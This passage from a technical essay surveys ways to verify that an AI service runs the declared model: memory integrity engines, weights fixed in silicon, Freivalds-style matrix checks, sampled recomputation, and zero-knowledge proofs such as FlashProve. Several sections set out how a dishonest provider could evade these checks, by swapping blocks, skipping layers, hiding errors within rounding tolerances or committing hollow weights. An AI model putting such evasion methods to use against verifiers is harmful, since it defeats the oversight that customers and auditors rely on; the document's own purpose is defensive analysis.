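These checks take up memory and slow the accelerator. Xuan, Wang and colleagues point out in *SeDA* (2025) that an eight-byte MAC for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to memory traffic. The 70-gigabyte model would need 8.75 gigabytes for MACs and another 7.7 gigabytes for seven-byte version numbers, before counting the rest of the tree. In their simulation of a server accelerator, protection modelled on Intel's SGX, with MACs, version numbers and a tree, increased memory traffic by 30% and made the accelerator 22% slower.

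### Why weights need less protection than other data

A general-purpose processor must handle writes from any program, anywhere in memory, at any time. An accelerator running a model is much more predictable, because it never changes the weights and it reads them in an order that the software can determine in advance.

The weights shouldn't change after loading, so they can all share one version number. The chip keeps that number on the die and raises it only when someone loads a new model, so the weights need no version numbers stored in memory and no tree. The accelerator does write intermediate results, but it writes them in a regular pattern and can calculate their version numbers from its position in the program. MGX, a 2022 design, generates version numbers this way from information on the chip. In Xuan and colleagues' simulation, MGX added 12.5% to memory traffic, almost exactly as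 much as the MACs add alone.

The next saving comes from using fewer MACs. Accelerators read weights in large pieces, so one MAC can cover 512 bytes instead of 64. But the engine has to read the whole block to check it, even if the accelerator needs only part of it. Some of the saving is therefore lost when the blocks don't line up with the pieces the accelerator reads.

Securator, a 2023 design, combines all the MACs in a layer into one using XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. As the chip reads the layer, the engine computes each block's MAC and XORs it into the running result. At the end, it compares that result with a single stored value.

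XOR gives the same result in any order, so the chip can read the blocks in whatever order is convenient. But this can also let an attacker rearrange the blocks without being detected. If the MACs don't depend on where the blocks belong, swapping two blocks in a layer leaves the combined value unchanged, even though the layer now computes something different. Xuan and colleagues prevent this in SeDA by including each block's address, version number, layer and position within the layer in its MAC. Gan and Ghodsi use a similar method for one of Sentry's hash functions, which mixes each block's index into its hash before adding up the hashes.

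SeDA can also combine the MACs of all the layers into one for the whole model. It sets the block size for each network to fit the pieces the accelerator reads. The few remaining MACs can stay on the die, so checking them adds no memory traffic.

### How the designs compare

Xuan and colleagues simulated SeDA alongside versions of SGX and MGX, but they give no overhead figures for Securator or GuardNN. GuardNN, a 2022 design by the same four researchers as MGX, is meant to keep the trusted part of the accelerator small.

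| Design | How it protects data in memory | Simulated slowdown, server accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | A MAC and a version number for each block, plus a tree | 22.0% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | The same, with larger blocks | 8.5% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | A MAC for each block; version numbers generated on the chip | 10.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | The same, with larger blocks | 4.3% |
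| SeDA | Block MACs combined for each layer or for the whole model | Under 1% |
| Securator | MACs of 32-byte blocks combined for each layer | Not given |
| GuardNN | A secure accelerator with a small trusted part | Not given |

According to the numbers, most of the overhead comes from moving the extra data, and designers can remove nearly all of it. The numbers are less useful for ranking the designs, because Xuan and colleagues had to recreate the rival ones themselves. A test by someone with no design in the comparison would be more convincing.

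Scaling to modern accelerators is a bigger concern. The simulated server accelerator copies Google's first TPU and reads memory at 20 gigabytes per second. A modern accelerator reads three terabytes per second, 150 times as fast. If its integrity engine ran at one billion cycles per second, it would have to check about 3,000 bytes per cycle, or 47 blocks of 64 bytes. Many copies of the circuit running in parallel should be able to do this, but each copy takes up space on the die. Xuan and colleagues estimate the area and power of SeDA's encryption circuits, but not of the circuits that compute the MACs.

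The workloads were also small by current standards. The simulation covered 13 networks, mostly for tasks such as recognising images or recommending products. One was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The protected memory was only 16 gigabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model wouldn't have fitted.

Some current language models, known as mixture-of-experts models, would also need a different arrangement of MACs. Each layer contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. The engine can't check a MAC for the whole layer if the chip reads only part of it, so each expert would need its own MAC. A model with 60 layers and 256 experts per layer would need about 15,000 MACs. At eight bytes each, they would take up 123 kilobytes, which could still fit on the die.

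SeDA's encryption also has a weakness. To avoid using many encryption circuits, it encrypts one 64-byte block with several variations of the same random-looking pad, made by combining the pad with different parts of the expanded key. In the basic version, the difference between two variations is the same for every block in the memory. Someone who already knows some of the weights, as anyone would with a public model, could calculate this difference and perhaps recover the key. This seems a serious problem for keeping the weights secret, but it shouldn't affect the integrity check, which uses a separate key.

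As far as I can tell, nobody has built SeDA, GuardNN, MGX or Securator into a data-centre-sized accelerator. The case for these designs rests on simulations and on the sound general idea that protecting read-only data adds little overhead.

### When the alarm comes too late

Combining MACs saves memory traffic but delays detection. With one MAC per block, the engine can reject altered weights before the compute units use them. With one per layer, the accelerator has already computed with the altered weights by the time the engine finds the error. With one for the whole model, the engine can't complete the check until the end of the pass.

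This is acceptable if the chip holds back its output until the check is complete. With the 70-gigabyte model, the engine would check all the weights every 23 milliseconds at best, and the chip would hold each new word fragment until the check finished. ECC's 10-millisecond delay was dangerous because the corrupted data remained usable until the GPU stopped the program. An integrity engine that raises its alarm late would have to block every way out of the chip, including writes to other machines' memory.

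### From unchanged memory to the right model

An integrity engine shows only that the memory still contains what the chip wrote there, so it would protect the 70-billion-weight model just as well as the 405-billion one. To tie this protection to a particular model, the chip also has to hash the weights as they arrive, include the hash in its attestation report, and start checking MACs before the stored weights can change. The verifier can then compare the reported hash with the one the developer signed.

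Privileged software can still replace the weights without being detected. Xuan and colleagues assume that the accelerator is secure and that everything connected to it is not. Their design can therefore catch someone who alters the memory directly or interferes with the bus. But if the driver sends the chip a command to overwrite the weights, the engine will compute valid MACs for the new ones.

A designer could solve this with a lock that rejects all writes to the weights after loading, until the next restart. The designer could also put the weights' version number in every attestation report. If reports at nine and eleven showed the same number and hash, and the engine had raised no alarm, the verifier could conclude that nobody had replaced the weights in between. This would support claim 2 much more strongly than current GPU reports, which cover firmware and settings. SeDA doesn't include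 either feature, but both seem simple compared with the engine itself.

For weights, the chip could use ordinary hashes instead of MACs. A model with 80 layers needs only 80 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 2.5 kilobytes. The chip could store them on the die and check each layer against its hash during every pass. Unlike MACs, hashes can be checked by outsiders, so if the developer signed a list of them, the chip could check the weights against that list. However, circuits that hash three terabytes per second would probably be larger than circuits for a fast MAC.

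The developer would also have to sign the version of the weights that the chip uses. Inference software often rearranges weights to suit the chip, stores them in fewer bits, or divides each layer among several accelerators. Each of these steps changes the hashes. A provider would need either a signed list of hashes for its arrangement or a trusted program that converts the developer's files and reports the new hashes.

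Even with these protections, a program could read another model from a different part of memory. The chip can prevent this by accepting weights only from the locked region, but then it must distinguish weights from the other numbers it reads. This is difficult because the matrix unit multiplies weights and intermediate results in the same way. Checking the arithmetic itself can avoid this problem.

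### Weights built into the chip

The most direct way to stop weights from changing is to make them part of the circuit. The start-up Taalas is developing such chips, each designed for a particular model. The factory sets the weights in the pattern of transistors and wires, as it does for the fixed startup code in an ordinary processor. Software can't overwrite them, and Rowhammer can't alter them because they aren't stored as electric charge. An owner with a focused ion beam might alter a few connections on one chip, but replacing billions of weights this way isn't feasible.

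Verification becomes simpler because the verifier can check claims 1 and 2 by identifying the chip. If the manufacturer certifies that chips with certain keys contain a certain model, the verifier only needs a fresh signature from one of those keys. It doesn't have to hash 70 gigabytes or account for changes since nine o'clock. The precision is also fixed, so the provider can't switch that chip to an 8-bit copy.

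The check then depends on the factory having put the developer's weights in the chip. Somebody has to confirm this, either by inspecting sample chips or by comparing their answers with those of a known copy. Comparing answers could work better here than it does for a remote service, because an inspector who has the chip knows the answers come from it. But the comparison could still miss a backdoor that responds only to an unusual input.

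However, nobody can update a model whose weights are fixed in the chip. A developer who discovers a backdoor, or a jailbreak that more training would fix, has to manufacture new chips and persuade every owner to replace the old ones. Such a chip might suit a small model that does the same job for years, but most providers replace their models too often to find it attractive.

Size is another limit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in four bits each, contains 280 billion bits, while an NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors. A large model would therefore probably need several chips, and the intermediate results would have to travel between them over connections that someone could tap or alter.

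The chip also needs ordinary writable memory for the prompt, the intermediate results and the record of the conversation so far, because these differ from one request to the next. If that memory can hold a low-rank adapter, the verifier also needs a hash of the adapter and an integrity engine to protect it.

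## Can a circuit check that each calculation was done correctly?

A provider can keep the right weights in memory and pass every hash and MAC check, yet still skip some layers or multiply at lower precision than it declared. Ruling this out requires checking the results of the arithmetic. Repeating all of it would take a second accelerator that the verifier trusts, which would make the first one unnecessary. But most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes much less computation than producing one.

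### Checking a product without repeating it

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard method in 1977. Suppose the accelerator multiplies matrix A by matrix B and returns C. The checker generates a column of random numbers, r. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two match, because A(Br) always equals (AB)r.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. The checker draws r = (2, 3) and calculates as follows.

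1. Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
2. A(Br) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
3. Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239)

The second numbers differ, so C is wrong.

The checker would have missed this error if the second entry of r had been zero. For any wrong entry in C, at most one value of the matching entry in r can hide the error once the other entries of r are fixed. If the checker picks each entry from S equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/S. Repeating the check k times with new vectors reduces this bound to 1/S^k. With a million possible values and two checks, the probability is at most one in a trillion.

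For n × n matrices, each of the three steps takes n² multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes n³. The check therefore takes 3/n as many multiplications as the product. When n is 8,192, that is about 201 million instead of 550 billion, or 0.04%.

Real GPUs don't achieve this ratio. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) measured the check with ten repetitions, which should take 0.37% of the multiplication's time at this size. It took 2.5% on an NVIDIA H100 and 4.7% on an AMD MI300X, because multiplying by thin matrices leaves much of a GPU idle. At n = 1,024, the check took longer than the multiplication on both GPUs. At n = 32,768, it took less than 0.6% of the multiplication's time.

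Those figures are for 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more common in practice, the H100 computes the product faster, and the check's relative overhead at the largest size rose from 0.48% to 2.69%. In these tests the GPU checked its own work, which can reveal a fault but not a dishonest operator.

### Why fixed checksums aren't enough

Engineers have used a related method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, since the 1980s to find hardware faults. It adds a row of column sums to A and a column of row sums to B. The product then has an extra row and column, which should equal the column sums and row sums of C.

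In the example, A's column sums are (4, 6). Multiplying them by B gives (62, 72), the column sums of the correct product. B's row sums are (11, 15), and multiplying A by them gives (41, 93), the correct row sums. If a fault turns 50 into 51, the sums of the second row and second column are both too large by 1. The wrong entry is where that row and column meet, and subtracting 1 corrects it.

Such faults occur in large data centres. Veit cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, in which silent data corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s.

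However, an adversary can satisfy these checksums with a wrong result. Suppose the accelerator returns the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51). Every entry is wrong, but the row sums are still 41 and 93, and the column sums are still 62 and 72. Random faults rarely cancel out like this, but someone who knows the checksums can choose errors that do, in a matrix of any size.

The weakness comes from using a publicly known vector. B's row sums are B multiplied by (1, 1), so the extra column is Freivalds' check with r fixed at (1, 1). With the secret vector (2, 3), the false product gives (103, 237) instead of (104, 236), and the check fails. The errors would cancel only if both entries of r were the same, and an adversary who doesn't know r can't choose errors knowing they will cancel.

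The checker can also draw r after the accelerator has committed to its answer. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a trusted module that ties the exact bytes of A and B to its own records, freezes the GPU's answer, and then draws secret random vectors. Afterwards the module uses only the frozen copy, so the answer can't change between the check and its use. The module is designed for a cryptographic protocol that divides a computation between parties, and the check is optional, but a checker for AI models would need the same order of steps.

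### Slalom: a slow trusted processor and a fast untrusted one

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used Freivalds' check to verify neural network computations run on an untrusted GPU. The trusted part was Intel's SGX, a TEE on a desktop processor, which had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. For each layer of the network, the system does the following.

1. The TEE sends the layer's input to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights.
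2. The TEE checks the product.
3. The TEE applies the layer's non-linear function itself and uses the result as the next layer's input.

A non-linear function is a step such as replacing every negative number with zero. In VGG16, an image-recognition network, these functions made up only about 1.5% of the computation, so the TEE could compute them.

When a layer processes one input at a time, it multiplies its weights by a single vector, and *Maverick* (2026) points out that the basic check then takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. This happens when a language model writes one word fragment at a time for one customer. Checking many customers' inputs together helps because they all use the same weights.

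Slalom uses a check that takes less computation but requires the weights to stay the same. Before the service starts, the TEE randomly picks a secret vector s, multiplies the layer's weight matrix W by it, and stores the product Ws. When the GPU later returns output y for input x, the TEE multiplies y by s, multiplies x by Ws, and compares the two numbers. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, this takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 67 million.

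This also checks that each result came from the right weights. If the GPU uses a smaller model or a quantized copy, y will be wrong and the check will fail, whatever the GPU's memory contains. The TEE doesn't need to keep the weights either, which for VGG16 reduced the stored data from 550 megabytes to 36. A 70-billion-weight model made entirely of 8,192-by-8,192 matrices would have about 1,040 of them, and their Ws vectors would take up 34 megabytes at four bytes per number.

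The TEE can reuse s for every layer and every input, but only while s stays secret. Someone who extracts s from the TEE can construct false outputs that pass the check.

Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole network inside the TEE. Slalom increased throughput by a factor of up to 20 for VGG16, 6.6 to 14.4 for the ResNet family of networks, and 3.6 to 6.4 for MobileNet, which gained less because it does little arithmetic per layer. For a 50-layer network, a wrong result had less than a one in 22 billion chance of passing the check. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the TEE alone, so verification still slowed the computation considerably, even with Slalom.

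Slalom doesn't cover training. The weights change after every step, so the TEE would have to keep recalculating Ws.

Nobody seems to have published an AI accelerator with such a checker built in. Recent work still runs the check as software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) applies it to products from tensor cores, the matrix circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs, in a puzzle used to measure how heavily a GPU is in use. A correct solution doesn't show that the GPU ran the right model for its customers. A circuit beside the matrix unit could read inputs and results as they pass and avoid most of Slalom's traffic between processors, but someone would have to build one to measure its overhead.

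### Repeating a random sample of the work

Freivalds' check works only for matrix products and similar linear operations. A small trusted core could check any kind of operation by repeating it, but it could repeat only a few of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors they count on a Blackwell chip, which would let it check about one operation in 192.

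If it chooses them at random, its chance of catching a cheat depends on how many operations are false.

| False operations | Chance that the core checks none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

As with sampled blocks of weights, this works much better against large changes than small ones. Passing off a smaller model's answer of 1,000 word fragments takes at least 1,000 false operations, one per fragment, but changing a single "yes" to "no" might take only one.

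These figures assume that the core selects each operation independently and with equal probability. As with random checks of memory, whoever controls the accelerator must not know in advance what the core will select, so the accelerator has to commit to each result before the selection is revealed. The core also has to receive the true inputs and outputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify memory reads that travel over PCIe, and that checks become difficult if the result depends on something inside the accelerator that the core can't see. They also leave open how to time the checks without slowing parallel work.

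*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a software system that meets some of these conditions. The provider divides a fine-tuning run or an answer into blocks and submits hashes of the data at the boundaries between them. The customer picks blocks at random, and a TEE recomputes them. If the provider falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checked ten, the chance of detection would be about 65%.

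The customer should wait until the provider has submitted all its hashes before checking any blocks, because earlier checks can reveal which blocks the customer tends to pick. An attacker's best strategy is to put all the false work into as few blocks as possible.

For large matrix products, Freivalds' check is better than partial recomputation. It covers every entry with 0.04% of the work, while a core that repeats 0.5% of the work covers only 0.5% of the entries. A sensible design would use Freivalds' check for these products and recomputation for everything else.

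### Why honest results differ

So far, every correct result has matched exactly. This holds for whole numbers but not for the floating-point numbers that most models use. A computer rounds floating-point results after each step, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258.

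A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each entry of a matrix product and divides the work among many circuits. Manufacturers' programs legitimately reorder sums and merge operations, so results can differ between types of GPU and even between two runs on the same GPU (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025, *TAO*).

Small differences can change the text a model produces. Veit cites a test of a 7-billion-weight model on 12 setups that differed only in the type and number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of the questions with bfloat16 and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. A verifier who ran the same model on a different GPU and compared the text would accuse honest providers.

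One remedy is to use deterministic kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. A trusted core that follows the same order and rounding rules can then compare results bit for bit. Deterministic kernels can be slow. Veit cites a 37.9% loss of throughput in FlashAttention-3, a program that computes the attention step, but that figure is for the backward pass, which is used only in training.

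Rounding differences remain a problem for Freivalds' check even with deterministic kernels, which make the accelerator always work in the same order. The check computes A(Br), which involves different sums from the ones that produced C, so the rounding differs.

Using whole numbers solves this problem for both methods, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. Slalom converts all weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5%. Providers that use floating-point numbers need a tolerance, a limit below which the checker ignores differences.

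### How much can a tolerance hide?

Veit took correct products, changed one entry by different amounts, and ran Freivalds' check with 20 repetitions. When the change was half the tolerance or less, the check never detected it. At 1.5 times the tolerance, it detected the change in all 40 trials. Repetition reduces the risk of missing an error because of an unlucky random vector, but it can't reveal a change within the tolerance.

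An attacker could exploit this tolerance by adding a small error to every operation, chosen to push the model towards a different answer. Whether the attack works depends on how tight the tolerance is. Yao and colleagues compared setting it by calculating the worst rounding error that floating-point arithmetic permits and by running the model on several types of GPU to measure how much untampered results differ. For transformers, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

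They then attacked four models with errors designed to stay within the limits. Under the worst-case limits alone, up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, succeeded. Under the measured limits, no attack succeeded on any model, even with limits three times looser, and no honest result failed the check.

This is encouraging, but the tests used 32-bit numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that bfloat16 errors are too large for a meaningful guarantee and leave a gap attackers can exploit. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A provider that serves a model in bfloat16 would have to switch to a slower format or accept a weaker check.

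Checking shorter pieces of the computation helps, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. A checker that starts each operation from the accelerator's own recorded inputs needs to tolerate only the rounding in that operation. This should expose some changes of precision, such as secretly using an 8-bit format instead of bfloat16. Bfloat16 rounds a number by up to about 0.4%, while one common 8-bit floating-point format rounds by up to about 6%, which should produce errors well above the tolerance.

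The provider also has to declare its arithmetic precisely. Veit lists four GPU programs that could all truthfully be described as supporting 8-bit floating point, although their results differ by more than about 1%. The programs differ in how they store inputs, what precision they use for sums, and when they switch to a larger format. Unless the declaration covers these choices and the permitted error, a failed check could mean either that the provider cheated or that the two sides understood "8-bit" differently.

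### What the matrix checks miss

Slalom's method is poorly suited to attention, the step in which a language model relates each word fragment to the earlier ones. Attention uses matrix products, but both matrices depend on the customer's text, so the TEE can't prepare anything in advance. The matrices also grow quickly with the length of the prompt. A prompt of 6,000 word fragments produces a table of 36 million scores, and each layer produces many such tables. The model then turns the scores into proportions with softmax, a non-linear function that requires an exponential for each score.

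Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, found that the Slalom-style method spends much of its time moving these tables to the TEE and calculating softmax there. When generating 10,000 word fragments, the method was slower than running the whole model inside the TEE without a GPU.

Their own system, VeriAttn, has the GPU compute the exponentials too, and the TEE only checks them. It was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style method on prompts of 6,000 fragments, and 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast when generating 10,000. The researchers, several of whom work for the company Zero Gravity Labs, built the version of the Slalom-style method used in the comparison. The TEE is Intel TDX, so an owner with the equipment to break TDX could bypass the checks.

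Other non-linear functions are easier to handle. They apply to thousands of numbers, while the neighbouring matrix product takes millions of multiplications, so a trusted core can repeat a sample of them or calculate them itself. Zero-knowledge proofs also cover these functions but require much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions another option, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest.

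The last step is sampling. The model gives a probability for every possible next word fragment, and software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A provider could calculate all the probabilities correctly and then return a fragment of its own choice. The trusted core could prevent this by picking the fragment itself, or the provider could commit to its random numbers in advance so that the core can repeat the selection. Tiny rounding differences can also change which fragment is picked when the random number falls close to the boundary between two fragments.

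Every operation can pass its check even if the provider didn't run the declared model. A provider could skip layer 41 by sending the output of layer 40 straight to layer 42, and every product it computed would still be correct. Slalom prevents this by having the TEE carry each result to the next layer. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses the hash of each block's output as the hash of the next block's input. A checker on the accelerator would need a similar record tracing each operation's inputs back to the customer's prompt.

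## Can zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip?

A zero-knowledge proof can link every step of a computation back to the customer's prompt without trusted hardware alongside the accelerator. The provider runs the model on any chip and produces a proof file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. A provider that skipped a layer or used other weights could produce a passing file only by breaking the cryptography or by extraordinary luck. The file reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the computation was correct.

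Xia and colleagues describe how these proofs work for neural networks.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, this is a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of numbers. Unlike an ordinary hash, it also lets the provider prove facts about those numbers efficiently.
2. The provider expresses the model in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. These numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the arithmetic is exact, so rounding differences disappear.
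3. It proves the matrix products with a method called the sumcheck protocol.
4. It proves the non-linear functions with lookup tables.
5. It links the proven output of each layer to the input of the next, so a skipped layer would break the chain.

### One round of sumcheck

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum. In the earlier example, the top left entry was 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Suppose 1 and 2 come from the customer's input, 5 and 7 are weights, and all arithmetic is modulo 97.

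The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line a(x) = 1 + x equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and b(x) = 5 + 2x equals 5 and 7 at the same points. The sum is therefore a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1).

1. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 275, which is 81 modulo 97.
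4. The verifier obtains a(10) = 11 from the input and b(10) = 25 from the commitment to the weights, together with a proof that 25 is right. It checks that 11×25 is also 81 modulo 97.

Suppose the provider falsely claims that the sum is 20. It needs a formula that passes step 2, such as 5 + 8x + 2x². At x = 10 this gives 285, which is 91 modulo 97, so step 4 fails. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at two points at most, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/97, about 2%. In a field with two billion numbers, that limit is about one in a billion.

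Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. The provider can also prove a whole matrix product at once, and the extra work then grows only with the size of the matrices.

The verifier doesn't have to be online, because the provider can turn the exchange into a single file by replacing each random number with a hash of everything it has sent so far. The provider can't know that hash until it has fixed those messages.

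Functions such as the exponential in softmax are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a table that lists the correct output for each possible input, and the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table. With 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows.

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof establishes claim 3, that an output came from the declared computation, for the committed model. This holds even if the chip has a backdoor, and regardless of what was in the accelerator's memory earlier. Checking the proof would also expose a secret instruction added to the prompt, because the proof would then cover a different input from the one the customer sent.

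But someone still has to establish that the commitment belongs to the right model. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. For example, a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. The provider could commit to a 405-billion-weight model made mostly of such layers, and its proofs would still be valid.

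An auditor who has an open model's weights can check the commitment directly. If the weights are secret, an evaluator can test the model and demand a proof with every answer. Customers who later receive proofs under the same commitment know they are getting the model the evaluator tested. Anthropic suggests this as one use for FlashProve, a prototype it released on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

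Proofs of individual answers don't help with claim 4, that the machine ran nothing else. They also don't hide the weights from the machine's owner, because the program that makes the proof has to read them. A developer who rents accelerators would still need a TEE or some other protection. Encryption may not be enough either. Ganji (2025) warns in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* that physical measurements can reveal weights even when a chip computes on encrypted data. Anthropic acknowledges that the time a FlashProve proof takes could also leak information about the weights, and that the prototype doesn't protect against this.

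The verifier no longer has to trust the provider's chip but must trust the software that checks the proof, and mistakes in this software can be serious. Xia and colleagues tested the public code of one proof system, zkLLM, and found that it rejected corrupted intermediate values but accepted altered weights, because it didn't link the weights to the claim.

FlashProve's developers tried to prevent such mistakes by writing one verifier in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proving that it accepts only what their theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so they also wrote a faster version in C++ for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test proof. But people still have to check by hand that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype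 for MoE models* (2026).

### What proofs cost

Each system's developers reported the figures below. They used different models, hardware and security settings, so the table shows the general scale and isn't a ranking.

| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Reported cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 word fragments | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
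| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | 270 million | 86 word fragments per minute | Server CPU |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Attestable | A sequence of up to about 16,000 word fragments | 31 billion | 53 word fragments per second | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | A prompt and answer of up to 1,024 word fragments | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active at a time | 110 word fragments per second | One H100 GPU |

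A VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long with a proof as without one. At that rate, 10,000 steps that normally take about 40 minutes would take 29 days.

Xia and colleagues also ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model and reported a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times, but their baseline looks wrong. The highest figure comes from 253 seconds of proving, which implies that the step without proving took 0.023 seconds. The forward pass alone takes about 29 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.09 seconds at its peak rate of about 312 trillion per second. The original figure of 1,000 is more believable.

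The slowdown reported for zkLLM seems too low because it appears to compare the time to prove one layer with the time to run the whole model. Proving one layer reportedly took 47.8 seconds, or 249 times as long as the plain computation. This implies a plain time of 0.19 seconds, which is about right for all 32 layers. Proving all 32 would take about 25 minutes, so the true slowdown is probably closer to 8,000 times.

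Other proofs about training require less computation but establish less. zkLLMPoT, for example, proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took, and the main operations of one audit of a 13-billion-weight model took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used or whether they followed the declared procedure.

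### FlashProve's numbers

FlashProve is much faster than earlier proof systems for language models. Anthropic compares it with VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second with the same model, so it needs about nine seconds for 1,000.

Before proving anything, the provider must compute the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, enough to keep a single GPU running at full speed for nearly five years. Each proof is about 19 megabytes. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, and doesn't require a GPU.

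Proving the whole workload with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, a common inference program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load (Help Net Security). The baseline is the speed at which vLLM reads prompts. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per word fragment than reading a prompt, so the overhead for long answers might be smaller.

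FlashProve's limits matter as much as its speed. Real conversations are often far longer than 1,024 word fragments, and FlashProve supports only mixture-of-experts models. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and picks its answer deterministically, whereas most providers use floating-point arithmetic and random sampling.

This difference affects nearly every answer. According to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every position. A provider therefore can't add FlashProve to its current service and expect its answers to pass. It could serve the whole-number model instead, or use a looser rule that accepts some deviations, but the looser rule gives a customer less assurance.

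### Attestable's claim

In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Attestable announced the figure of 53 word fragments per second. Three mathematicians founded it, two of whom had worked at StarkWare, which develops cryptographic proofs. The founders want AI companies and governments to be able to prove to each other how they run their systems, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

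The company announced in its launch post that it had solved a problem people considered impossible. Its technical post is more cautious and describes the benchmarks as "alpha results", as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. The test used Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Attestable proved a single sequence of 16,000 word fragments at 53 fragments per second, and four shorter sequences together at 77 per second. The proofs were 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes, and a CPU checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds, much faster than with FlashProve.

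The proof covers a modified version of Gemma. Attestable converts the inputs to all matrix products to 8-bit integers but keeps floating-point arithmetic for the non-linear functions. A provider that served the original model would therefore have no proof to offer its customers.

Nobody outside Attestable can check the result yet, because the company hasn't published its code, named its proof system or explained why a false proof would fail. It claims 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need about 2^100 attempts, but gives outsiders no way to test this.

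Attestable's claimed speed is at least plausible. It amounts to proving about 1.6 trillion uses of a weight per second. On the same type of GPU, FlashProve proves about 1.9 trillion, since it handles 110 word fragments per second with 17 billion active weights. But a fast prover is useless if it can also prove false statements, and the benchmark doesn't test for that.

### Why proving is slow

Sumcheck adds little work in principle, yet proving still takes many times as long as running the model. Xia and colleagues give four reasons.

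Accelerators are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. If a chip splits each number into eight 32-bit pieces, multiplying two of them by the simple method takes 64 smaller multiplications, and the result must then be reduced modulo a prime. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which suit the hardware better, but until very recently GPU provers did not use the matrix circuits.

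The prover also must account for every intermediate value, whereas ordinary inference discards most of them once the next layer has used them. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the weights. It can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes one layer at a time.

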